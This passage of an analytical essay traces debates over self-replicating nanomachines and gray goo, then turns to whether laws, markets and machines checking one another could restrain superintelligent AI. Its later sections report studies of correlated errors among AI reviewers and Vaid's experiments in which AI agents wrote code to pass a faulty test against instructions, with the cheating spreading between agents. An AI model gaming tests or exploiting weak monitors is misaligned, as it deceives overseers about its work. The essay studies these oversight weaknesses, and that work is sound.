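These limits share a weakness because copying is never perfect. If one machine among billions has a faulty counter, it keeps copying itself after the rest have stopped and its descendants inherit the fault, so natural selection would favour the machines whose safeguards had failed.

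Drexler therefore wanted replicators that could not evolve. They would carry several copies of their instructions, repair any copy that differed from the others, and shut down long before enough damage built up to cause a lasting change. He also noted that most computer programs crash when someone alters them at random, whereas living things often survive a small mutation. Organisms descend from ancestors that were good at evolving, but engineers could build replicators without that ability.

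### Safeguards against people

Drexler proposed to prevent theft partly by removing the motive. His limited assemblers would make only approved products, such as houses, cars or toothbrushes, and would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. Nobody could reprogram one without tools that only another assembler could make. If people could get almost anything they wanted from a safe machine, fewer would bother to steal or develop a dangerous one.

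Inventors would still want to try things that nobody had approved, so Drexler proposed the sealed assembler laboratory, a device about the size of a thumb that plugs into a computer. The user first tests a design in a simulation, then directs real assemblers in a microscopic working space at the centre, where they may build anything, including a dangerous replicator. Layered walls surround the space and let only data out. An attempt to break through them from either side destroys the contents.

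This arrangement is ingenious because it would let thousands of people study dangerous machines without anyone having to trust the researchers. But a malicious inventor could perfect a replicator in a sealed laboratory, then take the design to an unrestricted assembler and build it there. The laboratory is therefore safe only while no such assembler is available outside.

Drexler's last line of defence was the active shield. Microscopic machines spread through the environment would search for dangerous replicators and destroy them, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria.

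### The defenders' disadvantage

Drexler admitted that a dangerous replicator would be simpler to design than a shield that could stop all of them, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. The replicator would probably become possible before the shield, which was one reason he wanted the leading force to use its head start well.

He had several reasons for hope. Cells have fought viruses, and bodies have fought bacteria, for a very long time without molecular attackers gaining a permanent advantage. Defenders can stockpile machines in advance and fight on ground they know. Engineers could also invite hobbyists and professionals to test threats against shields inside sealed laboratories. If automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than people, defenders could do a million years' worth of design work in one year.

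The comparison with immune systems is only moderately reassuring. Immune systems protect most animals well enough for the species to survive, but individual animals often die of infections, and there is only one biosphere. Drexler's contests would help, because a shield could be tested against many mock attacks before a real one. The million years of design work are more troubling, because they require a very capable AI whose designs people could trust.

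A shield might also be dangerous itself. After Freitas published a detailed version, Joy called the idea "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone would deploy it, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Jacobstein (2006), who supports shields, concedes in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that a skilled attacker could turn an artificial immune system against itself, as happens naturally in autoimmune disease. He proposes several layers of security and constant improvement.

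### How hot would the goo get?

For fourteen years, the gray goo argument had few numbers beyond the doubling example. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) added many more. Robert Freitas was a research scientist at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas, and "ecophagy" was his word for the eating of the living world.

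Freitas began with a replicator of about 70 million atoms, smaller than Drexler's, and thought it might copy itself in 100 seconds. If copying speed were the only limit, the descendants of one machine could consume the biosphere in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. He then looked at what would slow them down.

Distance and a shortage of materials could both slow the spread of replicators. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, replicators would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single point, six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced points, and 40 minutes from a million. An accident in one laboratory would therefore spread far more slowly than a planned attack launched from many points. The designs of the time used much more sulphur than living things contain, and searching for it could slow copying by a factor of up to 41, although a better design might avoid this.

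Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators releases 100 megajoules, which gives about 5 × 10²³ joules for the last doubling. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more when it is warmer. His formula for the shortest possible last doubling is

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

where E is the heat to get rid of, R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant, T is the surface temperature in kelvins, and S is the power of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. In his simplified model, without greenhouse gases, the Earth starts at 281 K. At 285 K it radiates about 1.85 × 10¹⁷ watts, of which 1.75 × 10¹⁷ is heat from the Sun. That leaves 10¹⁶ watts for the replicators, so they need 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. If they work faster, the planet gets hotter and they are easier to detect.

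The result depends heavily on how much heat the replicators waste:

| Heat released per kilogram built | Last doubling with 4°C of warming | Last doubling with 19°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 20 months | 4 months |
| 10 megajoules | 2 months | 12 days |
| 1 megajoule | 6 days | 28 hours |
| 0.1 megajoules | 14 hours | 3 hours |

Once heat becomes the limit, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the remaining doublings together take about twice as long as the final one. With 19°C of warming and 100 megajoules per kilogram, they would take about seven months in total. The replicators would weigh some 50 million tonnes when this phase began, only 0.001% of the biosphere, so 17 doublings would remain.

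Freitas concluded that people would have enough warning to respond. He also thought gray goo was very unlikely to arise purely by accident, because designing it would take long, deliberate effort.

### Finney's reply and the gray dust

Hal Finney replied on the extropians' list within days. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), he welcomed the numbers but rejected the conclusion. The 20-month case made no sense to him because it assumed that the goo had to avoid noticeably warming the Earth while it devoured everything in sight. He mocked the idea that people would overlook the destruction: "Hey, we just lost New York. Naw, couldn't be". An attacker who did not care about being noticed would have no reason to go so slowly.

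He also questioned the 100 megajoules. By Freitas's own figures, plants need only 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon, and Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram of product might be possible in theory. At 10 megajoules, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Finney went further and suggested that the process would take only minutes with Drexler's best design, but he overstated his case. His figure of 76 seconds came from a calculation that ignored heat and assumed one copy every second, a rate Freitas considered probably unachievable. With heat included, even the most efficient goo would need several hours at 19°C of warming.

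Finney's best objection was that the defence Freitas proposed would need some of the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable. To protect all plants, animals and fungi, Freitas proposed about 10²¹ microscopic monitors that would enter every cell once a year. They would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, a tiny share of the world's power, but they would have to tell friend from enemy inside every kind of cell on Earth. Freitas had in effect matched defenders built with mature nanotechnology against primitive attackers that could not manage energy as well as a plant.

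One of Freitas's own scenarios is less reassuring than his summary. "Gray dust" would float in the air and use sunlight and carbon dioxide to copy itself, with each particle making one copy every 46 minutes. If people released it in enough places, it could blot out the Sun in about two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would first detect it at 1% of full darkness, three and a half hours before the Sun was blotted out. Very sensitive dust monitors might detect it at a hundred-millionth of the final amount, but that would still leave only 14 hours.

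Freitas also proposed a defense against the dust. Non-replicating robots, released from a million sites with 88 kilograms at each, would spread a fine net around the planet and sweep the atmosphere in about 24 hours. The dust would darken the sky before the robots could stop it, but the lack of light would then end its exponential growth, so the robots could catch up. The plan might work if the robots were already in place, which means people would have to build and test them before they had seen an attack.

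### Rules for machines that copy

Freitas wanted an immediate international moratorium on "autonomous foraging replicators", machines that can feed and copy themselves unaided, together with constant infrared monitoring from satellites. He did not want to ban research on all replicators, because some designs would be much safer than others.

A group of nanotechnologists had already begun to work out the difference. According to the Foresight Institute, the first version of its guidelines came out of a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, whose participants included Drexler, Peterson and Miller. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* records, one of the main principles was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment".

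Jacobstein defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains the machinery to build another like itself and the instructions for doing so. A designer can therefore make a replicator dependent by leaving out something it needs to copy itself. In a "broadcast architecture", the machine carries no blueprint and receives encrypted instructions from a transmitter. Turning off the transmitter stops all copying at once. In a "vitamin architecture", the machine lacks an essential ingredient, as in Drexler's original proposal.

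The guidelines also propose a way to prevent replicators from evolving. If a replicator must carry its own blueprint, the designer should encrypt it so that a single copying error turns the whole blueprint into nonsense. Mutants would then not work at all, so natural selection would have no variants to build on.

The rules were voluntary. Their drafters hoped that insurers would give discounts to companies that followed them and that rule-breakers would lose access to markets and patents. The American guidelines on genetic engineering from the 1970s gave some reason for optimism, because privately funded laboratories kept submitting their experiments for review even though they did not have to. Zyvex endorsed the principles in June 2000. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought them "a bit too cautious", but added that people could relax them later.

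Voluntary rules do little to stop a group that wants to cause a disaster. Jacobstein acknowledges that determined terrorists might, with considerable difficulty, engineer a replicator that could live in the wild. Governments showed limited interest. In May 2003, the United States House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into nature. In the version that became law, Congress asked only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

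### Factories in place of swarms

In the 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that the dangerous machines had never been necessary.

Early proposals relied on replicators because a single assembler is too slow. At a million atoms a second, it would need about 1.6 billion years to make one gram of diamond. Making anything of useful size would take enormous numbers of assemblers, and self-copying seemed the obvious way to get them. Phoenix and Drexler proposed a factory instead. Tiny machines fixed in place would make small parts, and other machines would join those parts into larger ones. The factory could make the parts for another factory, so capacity could still grow exponentially, but no component could copy itself alone. Jacobstein compares a machine removed from such a factory to "a light bulb pulled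 from its socket".

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler as writing that self-replicating machines need not be able to move about, use natural resources or mutate. Phoenix and Drexler wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous replicator, but they worried more about ordinary weapons, which a factory could make cheaply and armies would want. Gray goo has little military value because it would also destroy its owner's country.

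In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that fear of runaway replicators had held back sensible debate and drawn attention away from strategic competition. His complaint was reasonable, although his own book had started much of that fear.

The factory removes the risk that a useful product will accidentally turn into gray goo, but someone could still build gray goo on purpose, and a factory that can make almost anything might be a good place to do it. Safety would again depend on restricting what the factory may produce, as with Drexler's limited assemblers. The Foresight Institute took a similar view in its revised guidelines, stating that manufacturing does not require self-replication but that people will probably develop assemblers anyway and should prepare for them.

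### Sticky atoms and fat fingers

All these safeguards would be pointless if nobody could build an assembler, and Simson Garfinkel, a journalist with a degree in chemistry, thought it quite likely that nobody could. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, a debate with Drexler in the *Whole Earth Review*, Garfinkel (1990) complained that nanotechnologists treated atoms like the balls in a wooden model. Robert Silby, a chemist at MIT, told him that molecules "are not rigid - they vibrate, they have bending motions".

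Garfinkel objected that a single atom would stick to the machine's arm, and that pulling it off might take more energy than the machine had. A group of atoms would be easier to handle, but the proteins that move such groups can usually hold only one or two kinds. Garfinkel also argued that the machine could not see the atoms it was handling, because light with a short enough wavelength to show an atom is X-ray radiation, which the machine could neither produce safely nor focus.

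Drexler agreed about the X-rays but said an assembler would not need to see. Factory robots usually pick parts from a conveyor belt, where each part is in a known position, and assemblers could do the same. They would mostly add small groups of atoms, using specialised tools that all fitted a standard hand. He had calculated the effect of vibration and thought a design could allow for it. Molecules would reach the belt by drifting in from the surrounding liquid and settling into binding sites shaped to fit them, as they do in proteins.

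Garfinkel thought the tools only restated the problem, since each would still have to grip one molecule firmly and then let it go. He also noticed that Drexler was hard to refute, because he could answer any criticism of a particular arrangement of atoms by drawing another. This complaint is fair, but an argument against one drawing cannot show that every possible machine would fail.

Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, made a similar criticism in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that to control a reaction, an assembler would have to control all the atoms around the reaction site, perhaps a dozen. Each atom would need its own manipulator, and manipulators made of atoms would be too fat to fit in the space. They would also be too sticky to release the atoms they held.

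Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes build molecules precisely without gripping every atom, because molecules react in predictable ways once they are held in the right position. In their December 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley objected that assemblers that worked like enzymes would need water, and that enzymes in water cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factories would use no enzymes and would position molecules mechanically in a dry environment. Smalley accused him of living in a pretend world where atoms go wherever a computer program directs them, and of frightening children with stories about monsters.

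Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to a chosen iron atom, so people can make at least one reaction happen by positioning the ingredients. But they worked close to absolute zero and made one bond at a time, far short of a machine that does a million operations a second. Living cells prove that water-based molecular machines can copy themselves, but no comparable example exists for the dry, rigid machines that Drexler preferred.

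### Which technology would come first?

Drexler's shield needs automated engineers, and Bostrom thought in 1998 that superintelligence and nanotechnology could each help produce the other. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and assemblers should be able to build computers more powerful than a human brain. Programmers could then try methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, which he guessed might succeed within a few years, or upload outstanding human brains and run them faster. If the software proved too difficult and uploading was impossible, superintelligence would be delayed.

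Bostrom and Vinge agreed that nanotechnology alone would not bring a Singularity. Bostrom still expected nanotechnology to make progress very fast by 1998 standards, though it would take several years before people used it to make most things. He thought superintelligence alone might still bring a Singularity, although nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days.

Part of this argument is no longer needed, because neural networks became powerful on ordinary silicon chips, before anyone had built an assembler. The remaining question is whether superintelligence would soon produce molecular manufacturing. More's point about experiments applies here, since a fast mind could design many assemblers quickly but would still have to build one to find out whether it works. AI has already helped with the kind of design Drexler proposed in 1981. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went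 to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

If superintelligence led to assemblers, Benford's point that the machines would depend on people for electricity and hardware would soon weaken, because a molecular factory might supply both within weeks. A superintelligence could also give replicators the cunning they lack, and Drexler's safeguards against escape assume they have no such help.

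### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

Governments had turned their attention elsewhere by the time Drexler and Smalley finished arguing. In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported to the British government that they had found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They advised regulators to focus on more immediate matters, such as how tiny manufactured particles affect health. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* describes the safety of such particles as the one issue on which a broad consensus seemed to be forming. In 2006 the American National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing might eventually become.

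The word "nanotechnology" came to cover fine powders, coatings and very small electronics, which attracted government funding that Drexler's machines did not. According to a review by Fourmilab, Drexler dropped the word in a later book and called his idea "atomically precise manufacturing".

Some careful readers still think Drexler's engineering was sound. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson praises the 1992 technical book *Nanosystems* and writes that little in it "is likely to be very wrong". He is judging whether such machines are possible, which leaves open whether anyone can find a practical way to build the first one.

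Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who read *Engines of Creation* around 1990 and was convinced by it, has since changed his mind. In *Nanotechnology* (1995), an online notebook page he revised in July 2026, he writes that molecular technology exists and keeps improving, but has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". He does not blame timid or narrow-minded researchers, because even people inspired by Drexler, he says, ended up with projects that were wetter, messier and more random than Drexler's rigid machines. Shalizi expects powerful molecular technologies to "resemble biology more than clockwork". He still admires the book as serious speculation and thinks nanotechnology might have arrived later, or never, without it.

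Rick Danheiser, another MIT chemist, had predicted something of this kind in his interview with Garfinkel. He liked the idea of a tiny submarine that hunts for cancer cells, but he pictured it as an antibody attached to a molecule of snake venom. Chemists could make it in a laboratory, so it would not need to copy itself. Doctors now treat several cancers with drugs that join an antibody to a cell-killing chemical.

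If Shalizi is right, the dry assemblers in Drexler's scenario may never exist, and most of the calculations about their heat and sulphur would be irrelevant. But the basic danger does not depend on dry machines. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody had made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. Immune systems and predators recognise molecules largely by their shape, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants, with few natural enemies to stop them. The scientists recommended against creating them without strong evidence that they would be safe.

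## Laws, markets and machines that check one another

Companies and governments can do things that no single person could do or fully understand. People restrain them mostly from outside, through courts, competitors, newspapers and other governments, and seldom by ensuring that each has good intentions. Several writers of the 1980s and 1990s expected the same methods to work on superintelligent machines. Drexler wanted machines to be law-abiding citizens that check one another, Max More trusted the economy to absorb them, Brin relied on open information, and Sandberg relied on the spread of technology. If any of them was right, the argument's last premise fails, and the police could deal with a badly designed machine.

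### Money, partners and slow organisations

In 1998 More also questioned the assumption that a superintelligence would change everything within a few weeks at most. He thought this idea came more easily to computer scientists than to economists. A superintelligence that wanted to change the world would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would carry on at their usual pace. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity had only recently begun to improve, as firms reorganised their work around the technology. He expected superintelligence to speed up the economy in much the same way, and thought the old economic rules would still apply. He made an exception for a world that already had advanced nanotechnology and robots, where physical changes could be quick.

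People have some control over a machine that depends on them. A machine that designs a better battery needs chemicals, a factory, a loan and a safety certificate, and the people who provide them can ask questions or refuse. This control lasts only as long as people run the factory and the bank.

Vinge did not expect it to last long. He had told Benford that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure. He also told Sandberg that the world was entering an era of "instant" or "throw-away" infrastructure, so much better and so easy to install that owners of older systems would have to replace them, however much they had invested. One symptom would be lasting unemployment, with work going to machines and no new jobs appearing elsewhere. Anyone who then argued that economic returns would limit technology would have to ask "who (or what)" was receiving those returns.

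Companies might hand the existing economy to machines before the machines could build a new one. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, from August 2026, predicts that some institutions will become hybrids of people and AI, while others will become "agent-only" because agents are faster or cheaper. The company adds that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. A superintelligence that borrows from an agent-only bank and orders from an agent-only factory would not have to wait for the slow organisations More described. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect some delay at first, but competition between firms would steadily shorten it.

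### Whether one owner could stay ahead

Sandberg asked whether new technology spreads faster than the gap between leaders and followers grows. People who adopt a useful technology early gain an advantage that makes them more likely to get the next one early too. But followers can read the leaders' publications, copy their products and trade with them. In the 1980s, Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" because few people besides the rich had one, but by 1998 a sizeable share of the population did.

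He also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in everything. As knowledge grows, each project needs specialists from more fields, so the leading group has to grow by hiring them. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere in size between a small nation and the whole world economy. Even a very advanced group would gain by specialising and trading with less advanced ones.

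This supported his doubt that any one owner could dominate everyone else, because the owner would need a lead long enough to keep rivals from catching up.

The faster abilities grow, the more a given lead in time matters. If followers are a time L behind and abilities double every D, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as they are. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of two years, the leader is 19% more capable. If abilities double every four months, it is 2.8 times as capable, and if they double every week, 67 million times. Sandberg's argument is convincing for a soft takeoff, but in a hard one a six-month lag would be practically impossible to make up. He also assumed that the followers are human organisations with a human need for specialists, but a machine that can copy itself could supply its own.

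Cheaper technology also lets fewer people cause greater destruction, a danger that Foresight Institute's *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS* calls "small kills all". Making a nuclear weapon takes special materials and a large organisation, but machines that print DNA may become affordable at home. Even if no single owner were dominant, there could still be thousands of dangerous owners, and some kind of law would be needed to govern them.

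### Pensions for the human race

Hanson thought that existing law might be enough. In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), a reply to Chalmers's paper on the Singularity, he accepted that conflicts would arise between more and less capable minds, but said that such conflicts are common between generations. Old people depend on stronger, younger people who often have different values. They deal with this by saving for retirement and leaving money in their wills to those who treat them well, and seldom by controlling what the young believe.

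In the blog post *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson recommended "strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts". People would acquire property before machines overtook them, live on the income, and pay the machines to preserve particular loyalties. Because the machines would also rely on contracts with one another, they would hesitate to break their contracts with people, which would raise doubts about all the others. Hanson compared this with Chalmers's ideal, in which builders prove that a machine will always have benign values and that every machine it creates will have them too. He thought that even attempting such a proof would require far stricter controls than enforcing contracts would.

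If the economy doubled every year, $10,000 of savings invested in it would become about $10 million in ten years. Nobody would need a job, as long as the law still protected the investment.

A reader of the post described how machines could harm people without breaking any contracts. Oxygen corrodes metal, feeds fires and spoils lubricants, so machines would be better off without it. In the reader's example, 100 trillion machines vote to remove it from the atmosphere, and only 10 billion people object. Everyone already alive who needs oxygen gets a subsidy, but people born later have to buy it at the market price and pay for any damage it causes when it leaks. The reader added that hyperinflation could wipe out everyone's savings.

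Hanson's argument also assumes that machines could not take people's property without weakening their own property rights. But a legal system can remain stable while excluding some people from its protection. European settlers in North America enforced contracts among themselves, and their property law survived, even as they took land from the people who already lived there.

His best answer to this is advice he gave in 2010, which the post repeats. He wanted people to make the distinction between "them" and "us" less important, and machines to keep the peace with people through the same institutions they use among themselves. If uploads, companies and thousands of different kinds of machine all hold property under one law, it is harder to write a rule that takes property only from the original humans, and many of the machines might wonder whether they would be next. But such a law would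 have to be in place before people lost the power to insist on it.

Even perfectly enforced laws would protect people's wealth better than their control. Suppose that people and machines start with equal wealth, and that each year both fortunes double, but people spend a tenth of theirs while the machines reinvest everything. After fifty years people would be far richer than at the start but would own only about half of one per cent of the total. Because markets respond to money, people's wishes would then have little influence on them.

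### States that no longer need their citizens

Courts enforce property rights only if the state allows them to, and Drexler had already warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that states might stop needing their people. He argued that states had so far needed people because human labour was the basis of their power. A state with assemblers and capable AI systems could do without workers, and a totalitarian one might discard its citizens.

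No machine has to disobey for this to happen. The machines in Drexler's warning could obey every law, since the government that gives them orders also writes the laws. More's argument is little help here either, because a government that owns the power stations and factories does not have to borrow money or win over partners. Good's plan to put an oracle under the United Nations has the same weakness, because somebody would then have to restrain the United Nations.

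Drexler wanted democracies to develop the technology first, and to divide power over it as constitutions divide power between the branches of a government. This is reasonable advice, but people have usually defended constitutions by refusing to work, fight or pay taxes, and a state run by machines could ignore such refusals.

### A market of simple programs

Laws against burglary deter people with the threat of punishment, but rules inside a computer can make violations impossible. For example, a well-designed operating system can prevent one program from opening another's files. Drexler and Mark Miller built on this difference in *Markets and Computation* (1988), which sets out the theory behind their Agora system.

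In an "agoric" system, each program keeps its own data where no other program can read or alter it. One program can give another information, or the right to contact a third program, only if both consent. Miller and Drexler remarked that programmers who separated their code like this, to stop one part from disrupting another, had reinvented property rights.

They then added money, with the owners of storage space and processor time charging programs for using them. A program passes these costs on to whoever uses its services and may add a royalty for its author, so the person who wanted the work done pays for everything. Suppose that a program checks the strength of beams, uses two cents' worth of processor time for each check and charges three cents. Customers decide whether a check is worth the price, so no central planner has to know how important beams are. If customers pay, the work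 is worth more to them than the resources it used. If they refuse, the program's owner has a reason to improve it or stop running it.

Miller and Drexler expected that for very small jobs, negotiating a price would cost more than the job itself, so programs would group together into something like firms, each with a central plan. In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), they compared markets with biological ecosystems as ways to evolve software more competent than anything people could design directly. In an ecosystem, an animal can succeed by eating its neighbour, whereas in a market that rules out force, programs compete to be useful.

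People would keep control of such a system as its customers. *Markets and Computation* suggests that consumer choice could make it serve human purposes better than programmers could plan. This works only if the customers are people, or at least if people have most of the money, and the wealth calculation above shows how that could change. The rules also cover less than human law does. They can stop a program from stealing data but not from selling bad advice to a willing customer, so somebody still has to notice that the advice is bad.

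### How many spare cables?

Drexler proposed using machines to check other machines, much as people already use one institution to watch another. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, quotes his 1986 conclusion that "AI systems can control AI systems". He based his case for their reliability on an analogy with a suspension bridge that needs five cables.

In Drexler's example, each cable of a bridge has a 1 in 365 chance of breaking on any given day, and a crew replaces broken cables by the next morning. The bridge needs five cables to stand, so with six it falls only if at least two break on the same day. There are 15 possible pairs, so the daily chance is about 15 × (1/365)², or one in 8,900, and the bridge lasts about 24 years on average. With ten cables, at least six have to break on the same day. The chance is about 210 × (1/365)⁶, which gives an average life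 of 31 billion years. Drexler's original figures were about ten years for six cables and more than ten million years for ten, and a reader's later correction makes his case look much stronger.

The cables could also share a fault, such as a flaw in the steel, that has a one-in-a-million chance each day of breaking them all at once.

| Cables | Average life if cables break independently | Average life with the shared fault as well |
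|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 days | 73 days |
| 6 | 24 years | 24 years |
| 7 | 3,800 years | 1,600 years |
| 8 | 700,000 years | 2,700 years |
| 10 | 31 billion years | 2,700 years |

A million days is about 2,700 years, and adding spare cables cannot raise the bridge's average life above that. Testing the cables one at a time would never reveal the shared fault. With one spare, the fault makes almost no difference. With two, it more than halves the bridge's average life, and with three or more, it almost entirely determines how long the bridge lasts.

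Drexler knew this, and asked for parts with different designs. His whole case therefore rests on whether AI systems fail independently of one another.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Recent tests suggest that language models do not err independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If a question has three wrong options and the models picked among them at random, they would match a third of the time. Real models match more often than that, especially when they come from the same developer or share a basic design. Accurate models also agree in their mistakes more than inaccurate ones do.

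Part of the reason may be that some wrong answers look more plausible than others, so two quite different reviewers would both accept them. This would make the models seem less like copies of each other, but it would not help anyone who relies on the second reviewer to catch what the first missed. Suppose each reviewer misses one harmful answer in ten. Both will miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but one in twenty if the second misses half of what gets past the first.

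*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. People are likely to hand over more of the checking as they become less able to spot errors themselves, which is also when the models' blind spots overlap most. The paper adds that using a different architecture may not be enough to prevent this overlap.

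*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) is a closer test of Drexler's remedy because it compares two different kinds of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of a specialised "decision model", even when instructed to watch for its known weaknesses. The study included only two decision models, and human raters disagreed about some of the cases, so the result may not hold for every pair of designs. It still weakens the case for buying a second opinion from another company.

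People usually investigate when reviewers disagree and relax when they agree, so they can miss mistakes the reviewers share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a detector trained on the internal activity of two models to rank the claims that both accepted, with the most likely shared mistakes first. People could then check some of the agreements as well. Such a detector would be a useful extra safeguard, although it too would have to work on mistakes unlike those in its training.

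### Cheating that spreads

Machines can also pick up faults from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem for which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly, and forbade writing code merely to pass the tests, so an agent could not pass every test honestly.

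Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check had marked each program "accepted" or "rejected". With the same model and rules, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the next agent could still see each one, nearly always labelled "rejected". Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat, 59 went on to cheat. A line saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance and penalised the offender reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

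In Drexler's bridge analogy, this is worse than a flaw in the steel. Suppose that when one cable breaks, each of the others has a 94% chance of breaking before the crew arrives. A bridge with ten cables would then last about 37 days on average, half as long as one with five cables and no spares, because each extra cable might start the collapse. At 34%, the rate after the reviewer's rejections, the ten-cable bridge would last about eight months.

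The comparison is deliberately harsh. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Some agents may have copied the cheat because it showed them the only code that worked, rather than because they took its acceptance as permission. The cheating did not always persist. In networks of 256 agents, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, yet all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. In another experiment, where agents went straight to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others.

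Some of the results support Drexler. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so a team of different models that included it would have had at least one reliable member. But Vaid cites another study from 2026 in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival from OpenAI. Using a variety of models is worthwhile, but nobody can yet predict which ones will be reliable.

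Honest agents could also help if they spoke up early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat before the cheat had any label, 20% of agents cheated. When the same warning came after the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% cheated.

### Brin's open society and its records

Brin would have expected warnings to work. In 1998 he argued that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on mutual accountability, which requires information to flow openly. In *The Transparent Society* he wanted ordinary people to be able to watch the powerful as closely as the powerful watch them. He believed a society could not last if its technology outgrew its accountability. He expected a singularity, but thought that growing wisdom and openness gave people a fair chance of surviving it.

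Openness is a better safeguard than a single trusted inspector, who might be corrupt or mistaken. But it only helps if people can understand what they see in time to act, and it spreads bad examples along with good ones. Vaid's shared record was completely open to the team, and the cheating spread through it. Vaid mainly recommends keeping some tests hidden and marking nothing as accepted until it has passed them, which is sensible but slightly less open than Brin would like.

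Peterson and colleagues at the Foresight Institute think that Brin's system could limit abuses but would destroy privacy. They prefer a network of automatic monitors that shows nothing to people until it finds something on a list agreed beforehand. William Binney tried an early version, Thinthread, at the US National Security Agency. It kept information about individuals encrypted unless a judge found good reason to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and later adopted a similar system without the protections. In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) also wants filters and limits on the questions investigators may ask, so that they could look for a bioweapon or a rogue AI without reading everyone's mail.

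Such monitors would also be AI systems, so they could share the mistakes of the systems they monitor. They would also need rules that a government could not quietly drop, as one did with Binney's.

### Many machines in place of one

Drexler's old colleagues at the Foresight Institute have since turned his idea into a broader plan. Peterson and colleagues argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence. They borrow a thought experiment from Miller and Drexler in which someone puts an ecosystem in a box and passes problems and rewards through a window. A box of algae and fish can do little but turn light into chemical energy. A box containing a person can solve more problems, and one containing an industrial society vastly more. They say that this superintelligence has no single goal, and that it mostly serves people because they usually deal with one another voluntarily, when both sides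 expect to gain.

They would therefore add machines to civilisation instead of building one machine with perfect values to run it. Against Bostrom, they argue that if the builders of the first superintelligence can give it the right goal, the builders should also be able to prevent it from taking over. The builders could then release many such machines at once to serve many different owners, so nobody would have to settle what is good for humanity.

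If one laboratory makes the breakthrough, the many machines meant to check one another will be copies of that laboratory's machine, with different owners but the same flaws. The builders would also have to give up a commanding lead voluntarily. Peterson and colleagues themselves agree with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff is more likely than a slow one.

They insist that secure computers must come first, since the boundaries between machines hold only if the underlying software enforces them. Programmers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. One small operating-system core, seL4, has a mathematical proof of its security and has withstood an attack by professional testers. But trillions of dollars' worth of existing systems rest on weaker foundations. The three writers expect that even after a disastrous breach, companies would spend more on familiar methods that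 don't work.

They propose giving people whose skills no longer have economic value tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, so that everyone would own some capital when growth took off. This would extend Hanson's pensions to people with no savings, but it also depends on the machines respecting those rights.

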